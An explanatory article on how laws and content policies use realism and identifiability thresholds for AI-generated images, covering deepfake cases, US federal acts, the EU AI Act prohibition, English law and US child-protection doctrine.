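# Realism and identifiability as thresholds in content policy for generative AI

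## What do realism and identifiability mean as limits on generated content?

Legislatures, AI companies and the platforms that host AI-generated images, video and audio all restrict some of that content. Many of their restrictions are subject matter rules, which depend on what the content depicts (such as nudity, violence or a crime), regardless of its style or who appears in it. Others depend on realism and identifiability. Realism is the degree to which content would pass as a record of something real. Identifiability is whether a viewer could recognise a particular real person in it from the face, voice, body, name or context.

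Realism and identifiability come in degrees, so any rule that relies on them needs a threshold past which it applies. Software usually sets the threshold as a number, while statutes describe it in words. For example, the NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Congress on digital copies of people, uses the phrases "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable".

Content that crosses both thresholds is popularly called a deepfake, meaning a generated or altered image, video or recording that falsely appears authentic. In *Reframing Deepfakes*, the law professor Jennifer Rothman (2026) traces the word to a Reddit user who put real people's faces into pornography in 2017. She writes that people have since stretched it to cover convincing fakes of anyone in any setting, and that some lawmakers also apply it to fakes of objects and places.

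### One bribe, four pictures

A generated picture of a mayor accepting an envelope of cash can look like a photograph or a cartoon, and the mayor can have the face of the actual officeholder or an invented one. All four versions show the same subject, but the possible wrongs differ.

| | The actual mayor | An invented mayor |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks like a photograph** | Viewers may take it as proof of a crime that never happened, and the mayor's reputation suffers | Viewers may believe that some official took a bribe, but no real person has to answer for it |
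| **Cartoon** | Few people would mistake it for proof, but it mocks the mayor and may spread a false accusation | Hard to find anyone wronged; it could illustrate a civics textbook |

The top left picture has real counterparts. In July 2026 Petar Kulenski, mayor of the Bulgarian city of Pazardzhik, said he was reporting a video clip to prosecutors and the interior ministry. He said someone had used AI to make it look as if a municipal employee was handing him an envelope, according to the newspaper Sega in *Кмет се обяви за жертва на манипулация с изкуствен интелект* (2026). A profile called "Uncle Charlie" had spread the clip in a local Facebook group. Three months earlier, on the day before a round of voting in West Bengal, a candidate shared a video that seemed to show Bratya Basu, a minister from a rival party, taking money. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News concluded that the video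 was AI-generated.

A ban on depicting bribery blocks all four pictures, including the textbook illustration, and with no rule, all four are allowed. A rule that applies only to content that is both realistic and identifiable blocks just the photo-like picture of the actual mayor. A rule based on realism alone blocks both photo-like pictures. A rule based on identifiability alone blocks both pictures of the actual mayor, so it would also restrict political cartoons of real people.

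Rules based on subject matter can also miss a wrong completely. *AI deepfake accusation in College Park part of national trend, experts say* (Williams, 2026) reports on an apparent deepfake photograph of Bianca Motley Broom, mayor of College Park, Georgia, at a bar kissing a man who is not her husband. Vulgar abuse of the mayor followed online, and she said she was looking into legal action. No plausible list of forbidden subjects would include kissing, so whatever is wrong with the picture comes from its looking real and depicting her.

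Subject matter rules are practical because a moderator can apply them without knowing who is in the picture or whether anyone will believe it. Some people also object to certain material, such as extreme gore, regardless of its style or who it depicts.

Rothman makes a related complaint about deepfake law in the United States, where people have mostly sorted deepfakes by context, such as election campaigns, pornography and imitations of famous performers. She argues that this has hidden the considerations that matter, namely whether the person depicted authorised the fake and whether it deceives the public. These considerations are closely related to identifiability and realism but distinct from them. Consent is mainly relevant when the person is recognisable, and a fake usually has to look authentic to deceive. But content can cross both thresholds without wronging anyone. The rapper Eminem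 agreed to a music video in which he dances with a younger digital replica of himself, and a mayor could agree to play the bribe-taker in her own town's anti-corruption advert. Crossing both thresholds therefore makes a wrong likely, but whether the person consented remains a separate question.

### Three senses of "realistic"

People use "realistic" for at least three different properties, and a picture can have one without the others.

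The narrowest kind of realism is photorealism, which means looking like a photograph or camera footage. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) found that photorealism varies with the complexity of the scene, how long people look, and how much effort someone put into writing the prompts and picking the best results. It sorts the common giveaways into five kinds: impossible anatomy, stylistic oddities, objects that could not work, violations of physics, and details that make no social or cultural sense. The Basu video had more than one kind. Alt News slowed it down and saw a thumb vanish between frames and fingers blend into a notebook page. The supposed news bulletin also carried a Hindi channel name over a Bengali ticker. A voter watching once on a phone could easily have missed all of this.

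Photorealism is distinct from origin. Whether a machine made an image has a yes or no answer, at least in simple cases, and the answer is yes for both a clumsy fake and a flawless one. *Image Realness Assessment and Localization with Multimodal Features* (2025) draws this distinction and sets out to measure how real an image looks to human observers, which is the kind of measure a realism threshold needs.

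Realism can also mean that people believe an image, which depends on the viewer and the setting as well as the picture. In May 2025 a Facebook page posted an AI image of a sculpture of Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president, supposedly standing in the Netherlands. The faces and hands were visibly distorted and the post carried the hashtag #AI, but some commenters still thanked the Dutch for the sculpture, according to Interaksyon's *No Duterte sculpture in the Netherlands* (2025). Labels do not reliably prevent this either. A fact check in the San Mateo Daily Journal, *Images of NYC mayor with Jeffrey Epstein are AI-generated*, describes AI images that falsely showed New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, with Epstein. They came from an account marked as parody and had clear AI watermarks, but still spread widely with false claims attached.

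Content can also be photorealistic without being misleading. Cinema audiences regularly watch photorealistic special effects without believing that the events happened. In its guidelines on labelling deepfakes under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2026) therefore does not treat photorealism as sufficient and also considers whether content could mislead the audience it is likely to reach.

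The Commission also separates authenticity (whether content is what it purports to be) from truthfulness (whether what it represents is correct). The cartoon of the actual mayor shows why this distinction is useful. Nobody thinks the cartoon is a recording, but many people might come away believing that the mayor takes bribes, just as they might after reading a newspaper column. A realism threshold deals with fabricated evidence and leaves false accusations in general to other law, such as defamation.

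The remaining sense of realism concerns only the person in the picture. Suppose a dragon hands over the envelope, but the mayor's face, hands and suit are photographically perfect. The mayor is physically credible even though the scene is absurd. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) had human raters judge the photorealism of generated images separately from their plausibility. The dragon picture could score very well on photorealism and very badly on plausibility.

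Whether the dragon picture counts as realistic therefore depends on what a rule tests. The Commission's guidelines leave out scenes that defy nature and have no potential to mislead, and they give dragons as an example. A Danish bill instead tests whether the imitation of the person is realistic. *Proposal for Act amending the Copyright Act* (2025) would require consent before anyone publishes a realistic digital imitation of another person's physical characteristics. The dragon would seem to make no difference under that rule, although the bill's exception for satire might well exempt the picture. The bill was still a draft on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk in *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). Rothman's definition is closer to the Danish approach, since it requires a deepfake to appear to be an authentic recording of the person but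 does not require it to deceive anyone or have a realistic setting.

### Four ways to recognise someone

Generated content can most obviously identify a person by face or voice. A model trained on enough pictures of a person can reproduce that person's features, which in practice exposes politicians and celebrities most. A voice can identify someone without a picture. One of Rothman's examples is a robocall that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting.

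A bodily mark can identify a person when the face is missing or belongs to someone else. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) discusses *Brophy v. Almanzar*, in which a man sued the rapper Cardi B because the cover of one of her recordings showed his distinctive back tattoo on another man's body. If a town's residents know that their mayor has a scar across one hand, a picture of that hand taking an envelope may be enough to identify the mayor.

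A name or a caption can identify someone whatever the image looks like. If someone posts an invented face in a town's Facebook group with the caption "our mayor at lunch yesterday", everyone knows who is meant. The caption moves the picture from the right-hand column of the table to the left, although the image is unchanged. In their comments on the bill, Danish officials note that, under data protection law, an imitation may similarly count as personal data even if it identifies someone only in combination with other information. This is awkward for AI developers because they can see a name that a user types into the request, but the user may add the caption later on a platform, where only the platform can read it.

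Lastly, someone can edit a real photograph or recording of the person. In March 2026 a video circulated in which Mica Gonzales, a member of the Philippine House of Representatives, appeared to admit to receiving a suitcase of cash. She never said this. MindaNews' *Viral video of Rep. Gonzales addressing ‘suitcase’ issue is AI-generated* (2026) explained that the video's maker had fed an unrelated video of her into an AI tool. Editing extends the risk to people whose likeness no model has learned, because a single photo is enough. It also gives the developer better evidence than the other routes do, because the user has to upload a picture of somebody, though the developer may not know who that person is or whether they agreed.

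All four routes leave open who must recognise the person. Millions of people might recognise a film star and a few thousand a small-town mayor, but a private citizen may be recognisable only to relatives and colleagues, who may be the very people whose opinion that citizen cares about.

### The interests behind each threshold

The usual reason for a realism threshold is to prevent deception. Rothman lists what can happen when the public takes fakes for recordings: voters misjudge candidates, consumers buy products because of endorsements nobody gave, and courts lose confidence in images and voices as evidence. These harms can occur even when the fake doesn't depict a real person. Rothman calls such fakes "fictional deepfakes", a category that includes a photorealistic image of an invented mayor. She would regulate them when they are likely to pass as authentic people, and generally allow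 them when the fiction is disclosed or obvious.

The reasons for limiting depictions of identifiable people are dignity, privacy and control of one's own image, which are concerns much older than AI. Goodyear (2026), in *Dignity and Deepfakes*, starts from the portable camera, which amateurs known as "Kodak fiends" used to photograph strangers without permission. The press printed the more salacious pictures. Goodyear writes that a new right to privacy emerged in response and eventually became the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control certain uses of their name, image and likeness. Those early photographs were genuine, so the complaint cannot have been about deception. Rothman likewise holds that a fake can humiliate the person in it even when no viewer is fooled, though the scale of the harm may differ. She also mentions the distress of relatives and the financial interest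 of performers, since a convincing copy can take work from them.

Bariach and colleagues sort the harms of generated likenesses into seven groups and distinguish the harms of generating a likeness from the harms of distributing it. If a rival makes the photo-like picture of the actual mayor and keeps it on his own laptop, he has already used her face without asking, but he can't deceive anyone with it until he posts it. An identifiability threshold could therefore serve a purpose at the moment of generation, when the developer is the only company involved, while much of the case for a realism threshold concerns what happens afterwards.

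### Misses and false alarms

These systems generate too many pictures for people to check them all, so companies use classifiers, which are programs that assign content to categories such as "photorealistic adult" or "public figure". A classifier typically produces a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which the system blocks or labels the content. Any cut-off will put some pictures on the wrong side. Lowering it causes more false alarms, such as blocking a careful oil painting as a photograph or an invented mayor who happens to look like a real one, while raising it makes the system miss more of the pictures it is meant to catch. Juries and human moderators also make both kinds of mistake.

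Classifiers that sort by subject matter also miss harmful content. Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared automated moderation tools with human judgements of generated images and found that the tools were usually right when they flagged something but let a substantial amount of harmful content through. A rule that requires both realism and identifiability is even harder to enforce, because an image escapes if either classifier misses it. If each classifier catches 90% of what it should and their errors are independent, together they catch 81% of the images the rule covers.

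## How realistic and how identifiable must a sexual deepfake of an adult be to break the law?

US federal law makes it a crime to publish a sexual deepfake of an adult only if the fake could pass for a genuine picture of a recognisable person. A new EU prohibition on AI systems requires less realism, because the person has to look credible but the scene around them can be absurd. In England and Wales the image has to look like a photograph, and simply making one can be a crime. Some of these laws apply to whoever publishes the image and others to whoever makes it, while the EU prohibition mainly affects companies that supply the software. Sexual images of minors come under separate and stricter rules.

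### "Indistinguishable" to a reasonable person

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a U.S. federal crime, subject to several conditions, to publish intimate images of people online without their consent. The crime covers both genuine images and "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with technology, that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not tell apart from an authentic one. The definition applies regardless of technique, so it covers a face pasted in with editing software as well as the output of an image generator.

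The statute requires a fake to be "indistinguishable" from a real depiction, which is a high bar. Read literally, this would exclude any fake with a visible flaw, even one malformed finger. The reasonable person standard softens the requirement, because courts use that phrase to mean an ordinary, sensible viewer, and such viewers don't usually check for small flaws. But Congress did not specify how long this viewer looks or on what size of screen, and that could decide a close case. Such cases should become rarer as generators improve, since fewer fakes will have visible flaws.

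It doesn't matter whether the victim is fooled. This is sensible because she generally knows that the picture is fake. James Strahler, an Ohio man, was the first person convicted under the Act. Peter Beck reports in *Fake Images and Real Victims* that one of the women Strahler harassed could tell that some of the pictures he sent were not right. Strahler pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether a stranger would also have noticed.

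The words "as a whole" probably mean that the background counts too. Even if the person looks completely real, a reasonable viewer will know that nobody photographed a scene that could not exist, so the picture is hard to call indistinguishable from an authentic one. A prosecutor could reply that the comparison is with an authentic depiction "of the individual", so only the person has to be convincing. That reading seems strained, because the test explicitly covers the whole picture.

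### A face, a likeness or a birthmark

To be identifiable under the Act, a person must appear at least partly in the image, and their "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic" must be displayed "in connection with" it. Congress gave a unique birthmark as an example, and a distinctive tattoo like the one in the Cardi B case would presumably also count.

"In connection with" is broader than "in", so someone who posts a faceless fake next to an ordinary portrait of the victim has arguably displayed her face in connection with it. A name alone is a harder case because the statute's examples are all physical features. The natural reading is that a caption with the victim's name does not make her identifiable. A prosecutor could argue that a name is a distinguishing characteristic, but I think that is a stretch.

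The Act also doesn't apply a reasonable-person standard to identifiability, so it leaves open whether strangers must be able to recognise the victim or only people who know her. Victims apparently don't have to be famous. In May 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Cornelius Shannon with publishing deepfakes of about 90 women and Arturo Hernandez with publishing deepfakes of about 50. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* describes Hernandez's alleged victims as identifiable and notes that some were not public figures.

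### Consent and harm

A realistic fake of a recognisable adult is still not enough for a conviction. As the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains, prosecutors must prove every element of the offence beyond a reasonable doubt. Besides knowing publication, they are:

- the person did not consent to publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
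- what the image shows is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended to cause harm, or publication did cause harm, whether psychological, financial or reputational.

Consent must be voluntary and free from fraud or coercion, and someone who agrees to an image being made has not thereby agreed to its publication. So a woman who lets her partner make a deepfake of her for private use can still be a victim if he posts it.

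The condition about voluntary exposure makes more sense for genuine images, because a deepfake usually shows something that never happened. But it could matter for the person whose body is used in a face swap. If someone puts a celebrity's face on an adult performer's body, the celebrity could be a victim under the Act. The performer probably could not, even if she is recognisable from a tattoo, because she had already exposed her body commercially.

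The harm condition has two alternatives, and the second is fairly easy to meet. A publisher who thought the deepfake was a joke is still liable if the victim suffers psychological harm. Making a deepfake and keeping it is not an offence under this Act, and sending it to somebody may not be either. Congress did not define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service notes that a court could decide that a direct message to one person does not count as publishing.

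The maximum sentence for publishing a digital forgery of an adult is two years, the same as for a genuine image. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that Strahler received 15 years. But he also admitted cyberstalking and an offence involving child sexual abuse imagery, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, so his sentence is a poor guide to the penalty for a deepfake alone. The charges against Shannon and Hernandez, who are both presumed innocent, test the Act more directly.

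### Does a "fake" label help the publisher?

The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no clause on labels, and its wording could be read either way on whether a picture is still a digital forgery if the publisher stamps "AI-GENERATED" across it. A viewer who considers the whole picture, including the stamp, knows that it is not authentic, so it may not be a forgery. But it may still be one if the test concerns how the depiction looks rather than what the viewer believes, since anyone could stamp the same words on a genuine photograph.

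The second answer fits the Act's purpose better, since otherwise a publisher could escape prosecution by adding two words of text. But under the "rule of lenity", US courts may resolve real ambiguities in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The Congressional Research Service raises that rule in connection with the word "publish", and a defence lawyer could make the same argument here.

A label outside the picture, such as a caption or the name of a website, should help the publisher less because it is not part of the depiction. Federal agencies seem to agree. In June 2026 they announced the seizure of two websites, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, even though both names include the word "fake". Beck reports that the notices now on both sites cite the Act, but a seizure notice is not a court ruling on the legal effect of labels.

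The DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims sue, would settle the point for civil lawsuits. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not expressly allow victims to sue. Victims of leaked genuine images have had a federal right to sue since 2022, but whether that right covers deepfakes is unsettled, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*.

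In *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, Senator Dick Durbin (2025) proposed one version of the bill as an amendment to a defence bill. His definition keeps the test of whether a reasonable person viewing the image as a whole would be unable to distinguish it from an authentic one. It adds that an image qualifies even if a label, accompanying information or the setting implies that it is not authentic. The reason, given in the findings at the start of the text, is that the harms to victims "are not mitigated through labels". Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) describes the same rule on labels in its summary of the bill the Senate later passed.

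This makes the realism threshold mainly a test of photorealism, because the picture has to look authentic but doesn't have to fool anyone. Even if the harm doesn't depend on belief, the bill presumably keeps the threshold because without it the right to sue would extend to cartoons and paintings, which would be much harder to defend as a limit on free speech.

Durbin's text also goes further on identifiability. A person can be identifiable from "information displayed in connection with" the image, which would cover a name in a caption. The person's body must also appear in the image, but it would make little sense to require the victim's actual body rather than a generated one, because the definition covers images that falsely represent a person.

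The text covers earlier conduct than the TAKE IT DOWN Act does. A victim could sue someone who knowingly made the forgery but never shared it, if that person knew or recklessly ignored that she had not consented and that making it harmed her or was reasonably likely to. She could also sue someone who requested and received the forgery. Fixed damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct is linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

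The bill is not yet law. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but it had stalled in the House when the celebrity Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warns that supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before Congress adjourns.

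### Removal within 48 hours

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty, which took effect on 19 May 2026, may be the more useful part of the law for most victims. The duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host content from users, and to those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate imagery. Once a platform receives a valid request from the person depicted, it has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

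The request must be signed, give the platform enough information to find the image and contact the victim, and include a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. She does not have to show that the image harmed her or would fool anyone.

Whether the duty covers deepfakes is debatable, and the Congressional Research Service gives arguments for both readings. The criminal part of the Act has separate offences for "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but the removal part refers only to intimate visual depictions. Courts usually presume that different terms have different meanings, which would exclude deepfakes from the duty. But Congress defined a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, so the duty would cover deepfakes under that definition.

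The second reading is more persuasive. The requirement that a fake be indistinguishable from an authentic image is part of the definition of a digital forgery, so if the removal duty covers fakes simply as intimate visual depictions, it has no realism threshold. A platform might then have to remove a painterly image of a recognisable person even though nobody could be prosecuted for posting it.

Platforms also have good reason to delete material before assessing it. The Act protects them from liability if they remove lawful material in good faith, while ignoring a valid request can lead to penalties. The National Association of Attorneys General reports that critics, including the Cato Institute and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, object to the lack of safeguards against false complaints. Unlike US copyright law, the Act does not let the person who posted the material file a counter-notice.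 So the realism and identifiability thresholds in the criminal offence may have little influence on what platforms take down.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. On the day it took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or have no process for making them. It had already sent reminders to at least 15 large companies. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, points out that nobody yet knows what counts as "reasonable efforts" to find copies.

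The FTC then sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. It told them they appeared to lack a removal process and could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. This suggests that the agency thinks the duty does cover generated images, but the letters were not formal findings, according to the FTC's template. The agency was still inviting complaints in September, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and does not seem to have sued a platform under the Act so far.

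### The EU prohibition on AI systems

The EU's newest rule targets the tools used to make sexual deepfakes. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adds a prohibition to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the AI practices that the EU bans outright. The prohibition has applied since 2 December 2026. Lawmakers adopted it after nudification apps spread and sexualised images from Grok, the chatbot on X, caused an uproar.

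The prohibition applies to AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It covers audio as well as images and video, so a cloned voice can be enough, whereas the US laws cover only visual depictions.

Under Recital 12, "realistic" means depicting the person's face, voice or body "in a credible real-life manner". Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the binding articles. The context need not be realistic, so the dragon from the bribery example would make no difference. The depiction also doesn't have to match the person's actual appearance, which is important for nudification apps because they have to invent whatever the clothes were hiding.

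The recital excludes "cartoonish or physically impossible depictions of a person's body", which makes it unclear how to treat a photographic face on a cartoon body. The words "face, voice or their body" suggest that a credible face is enough, but the exclusion suggests that the cartoon body takes the image out. The exclusion probably prevails because it is more specific, although a victim whose face was perfectly rendered might object.

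Several other kinds of material remain unaffected:

- nudes that do not depict an identifiable person;
- realistic images of partly nude people that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity;
- artistic nudes that are not realistic;
- edits to an existing intimate image that make it no more revealing or explicit, such as changing the brightness.

Companies that supply AI systems, which the AI Act calls providers, break the rule if they market a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. They also break it if they market a general system that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. An ordinary photo editor that undresses people whenever a user asks would break the rule in this second way, even if its developer never advertised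 the feature.

The European Union's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and giving people a way to report abuse. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers must also respond when they observe misuse or someone reports it. The measures don't have to be perfect, but Article 5 itself requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, and there will no doubt be disputes about how reliable they must be. A system intended to make intimate material lawfully needs a dependable way to collect and prove the consent of the person depicted.

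Deployers, meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority, break the rule only if they use it for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so generating such material by accident is not a breach. A design studio can lawfully use a system with very poor safeguards to make landscapes, even if the provider had no right to sell the system.

The prohibition does not cover the many people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes them. A man who makes a deepfake of his former girlfriend at home is therefore generally outside the rule, and punishing him is left to national criminal law. The prohibition can still stop a company from supplying him with the app, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

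### Sharing and creating as crimes in Europe

Directive (EU) 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, sets a minimum for national laws in the EU. By 14 June 2027, member states must criminalise producing or altering material "making it appear as though a person is engaged in sexually explicit activities" and then making it publicly accessible online, if the person did not consent and the conduct is likely to cause them serious harm.

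The Directive does not define realism or identifiability. Its recitals describe deepfakes as material that appreciably resembles an existing person and would falsely appear authentic to others, which suggests a test of deception. That could help a publisher who adds a prominent label, but the recitals mention deepfakes only as something the offence should include, so it could also cover material that would not deceive anyone.

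A more serious gap is that the wording on manipulated material refers to sexually explicit activities and not to nudity, so a fake nude of someone merely standing there may fall outside the Directive's minimum requirements. The Directive's separate offence for genuine material does mention intimate parts, but the intimate parts in a fake are not obviously the victim's. Member states can close this gap in their own law.

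The law in England and Wales goes further than the EU minimum. Under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, as amended in 2023, it is a crime to share a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state without their consent, unless the sharer reasonably believed they consented. A computer-made image counts if it "appears to be a photograph or film". Parliament also created more serious offences for sharing such images to cause distress or for sexual gratification, but the basic offence requires neither a harmful motive nor proof of harm.

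Since February 2026 it has also been a crime there to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Parliament defined such an image as one that "appears to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person" and appears to show that person in an intimate state. Creating the image is a crime even if the maker never shares it.

"Appears to be a photograph" is an easier test to meet than "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction", because a photographic image of a person with a sixth finger still looks like a photograph. The words "or to include" should also cover a photographic figure placed in a painted or impossible scene. Neither offence covers drawings or paintings, however recognisable the person is.

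### Victims whom nobody can recognise

One objection to all these laws is that the identifiability requirement leaves out some victims. A woman may recognise her own photograph as the basis of a fake even though the maker has changed the face so much that nobody else would recognise her. The performer whose body appears under a celebrity's face may also be unidentifiable. And if someone posts a faceless fake captioned with the name of an 18-year-old female classmate, everyone at her school will know who it is meant to be, but a law limited to physical features may not protect her.

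In recital 14, the European Union's legislators accept that the prohibition interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but argue that it is proportionate because it is "closely tailored". It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, only systems that increase nudity or explicitness, and only material made without consent. Providers of systems with other purposes need only take reasonable and adequate measures. Under recitals 15 and 16, criminal law and national remedies for privacy, dignity and image rights remain available, which may help some of the people the prohibition doesn't protect.

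This is a good argument for requiring identifiability. Without that requirement, the prohibition would cover every realistic nude of an invented person. It would become a rule about nudity, and it would be much harder to say whom it protects. But the argument gives little reason to define identifiability narrowly, because a law that counts a name in a caption as identification would still not cover images of invented people. Durbin's text shows that such a law is not difficult to draft.

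The wider definition suits laws about publishing better than laws about AI systems, since an AI provider may never see the caption. The woman whom nobody else can recognise in her altered photograph is harder to help. She has a real grievance about what someone did with her picture, but it is closer to a data protection complaint than to the public humiliation most of these laws are meant to prevent.

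### Four test cases

The table applies each law to the same four hypothetical images. Each is a sexually explicit image of an adult that someone made with AI and posted publicly without consent, causing serious harm. For the EU prohibition, the table shows whether the image is the kind of material that AI systems may not produce. Courts have ruled on very little of this, so most of the answers are predictions based on the laws' wording.

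| | Photo-like, labelled "fake" | Painterly but recognisable | Face hidden, name in caption | Credible body, impossible scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TAKE IT DOWN Act, crime** | Unsettled; a label outside the picture probably makes no difference | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| **TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty** | Yes, if the duty covers fakes | Possibly, if the duty covers fakes | Probably not | Possibly, if the duty covers fakes |
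| **DEFIANCE Act (Durbin's text, not law)** | Yes | No | Probably | Probably not |
| **EU prohibition on AI systems** | Yes; the person still looks credible | Only if the painting is very lifelike | Doubtful, especially if someone adds the name later | Yes |
| **Directive 2024/1385** | Unclear | Doubtful | Possibly | Unclear |
| **England and Wales, sharing and creating** | Probably | No | Unclear | Probably |

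## Why do obscenity and child protection laws sometimes ignore realism?

Laws against sexual deepfakes of adults mostly protect the person depicted, so they require a recognisable person and a fairly convincing picture. Obscenity law protects a community's standards of decency, which a drawing can offend as much as a photograph can. Laws on sexual images of minors have several aims. In the United States the most important has been to protect the children whom abusers use to make the images. For that aim, it matters whether a real child was involved, which a realistic appearance can at best suggest.

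### The Miller test

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, but it does not protect obscenity. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court settled on a test with three parts, all of which the material must meet:

- the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to the "prurient interest", which roughly means a shameful or unhealthy interest in sex;
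- the work depicts or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that the applicable law specifically defines;
- the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The *Miller* test for obscenity considers a work's subject, manner and value. It doesn't require the work to look real or show a real person, and such a requirement wouldn't make sense because the test also applies to text. On the same day as *Miller*, the Court held in *Kaplan v. California* that a book without pictures can be obscene.

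A stylised work is still subject to the obscenity test, but realism may influence how a jury applies it. Jurors might find a photographic image more offensive than a sketch of the same thing, or see artistic value in a painting that they would not see in a snapshot.

### Harm to the child in production

The *Miller* test could protect some sexual images of real children, now usually called child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because a work can have artistic value even if someone abused a child to make it. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court therefore let states ban such material whether or not it is obscene.

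The Court's main reasons concerned how people make and sell the material. The images are a permanent record of abuse, their circulation adds to the child's injury, and sales give abusers a financial motive. The Court also thought the material had very little value, and noted that a filmmaker who needed such a scene could cast an adult who looked younger.

Whether an image is a record of abuse doesn't depend on its quality. A recording of a real child being abused is still a record of abuse when it is blurred, and a picture of an invented child is not one, however realistic it looks.

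### The first realism threshold fails

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography to all images, including computer-generated ones, that show what "is, or appears to be" a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. This was a realism threshold of sorts, since an image could be illegal because of how it looked even if nobody had used a child to make it.

The Supreme Court struck the provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Neither *Miller* nor *Ferber* could justify it, because it was not limited to obscene material and it covered images made without real children. The Court also worried that the wording could have covered serious fiction, including some film versions of *Romeo and Juliet*, since Juliet is thirteen in Shakespeare's play.

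The government offered four further arguments, and the Court rejected them all:

- Abusers could use virtual images to seduce children. The Court answered that the government cannot ban speech fit for adults because children may get hold of it.
- The images could encourage paedophiles to offend. The Court found only a remote connection between the images and any resulting abuse.
- Virtual images keep the market for real ones alive. The Court thought the opposite more likely, since few people would risk prosecution for abusing a child if a computer image would do.
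- Prosecutors would struggle to prove that an image shows a real child. The Court replied that "protected speech does not become unprotected merely because it resembles the latter", meaning unlawful speech.

Some of the justices were more concerned by the fourth argument than by the other arguments. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result, but wrote that the government might have a compelling case for regulating some virtual images if technology ever made the laws on real ones unenforceable. In 2002 the government could show that defendants were claiming their images were virtual, but not that this defence was succeeding.

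### Three rules in the PROTECT Act

Congress replied in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which has a separate rule for each of three kinds of image.

The US federal definition of child pornography covers computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, meaning that an ordinary person would conclude that the image shows an actual minor. Congress excluded drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor to make the image.

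That defence turns realism into evidence that a real child was harmed, which the defendant may rebut. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) quotes the Senate committee's report on the bill, which explains that prosecutors can make their case by showing that the children "appear virtually indistinguishable from actual minors". The defendant then has an "absolute defense" if no actual minor was involved.

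In 2003 it was reasonable to presume that a photo-like image showed a real child. The committee found that the overwhelming majority of the material did, because a fully virtual image was slow and prohibitively expensive to make. If 99 of every 100 photo-like images show a real child, the presumption is wrong once in a hundred times. If generators produce half the images, it is wrong half the time, and many more defendants have to prove that they are innocent of the graver charge. But the same change makes it harder for prosecutors to do without the presumption.

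A pending bill, the Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act, would remove the defence. It was still in committee in July 2026, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. Without the defence, a realistic image would be enough for a conviction even if no child was involved. The Court rejected a very similar rule in *Ashcroft*.

The PROTECT Act's rule for "identifiable minors" covers images created or altered so that a real, recognisable child appears to be engaging in sexually explicit conduct. Congress later used almost the same definition of "identifiable" for adults in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Prosecutors don't have to prove who the child is, and it is no defence that nobody abused the child to make the image.

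Congress had also banned such altered images in 1996, and the Court did not rule on that ban in *Ashcroft* because nobody had challenged it. The justices did remark that such images "implicate the interests of real children". Federal appeals courts have since upheld convictions for them, including the Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Mecham* (2020). The rule does not expressly require realism, but an image must make it "appear" that the child is engaging in the conduct, and a very crude cartoon might not.

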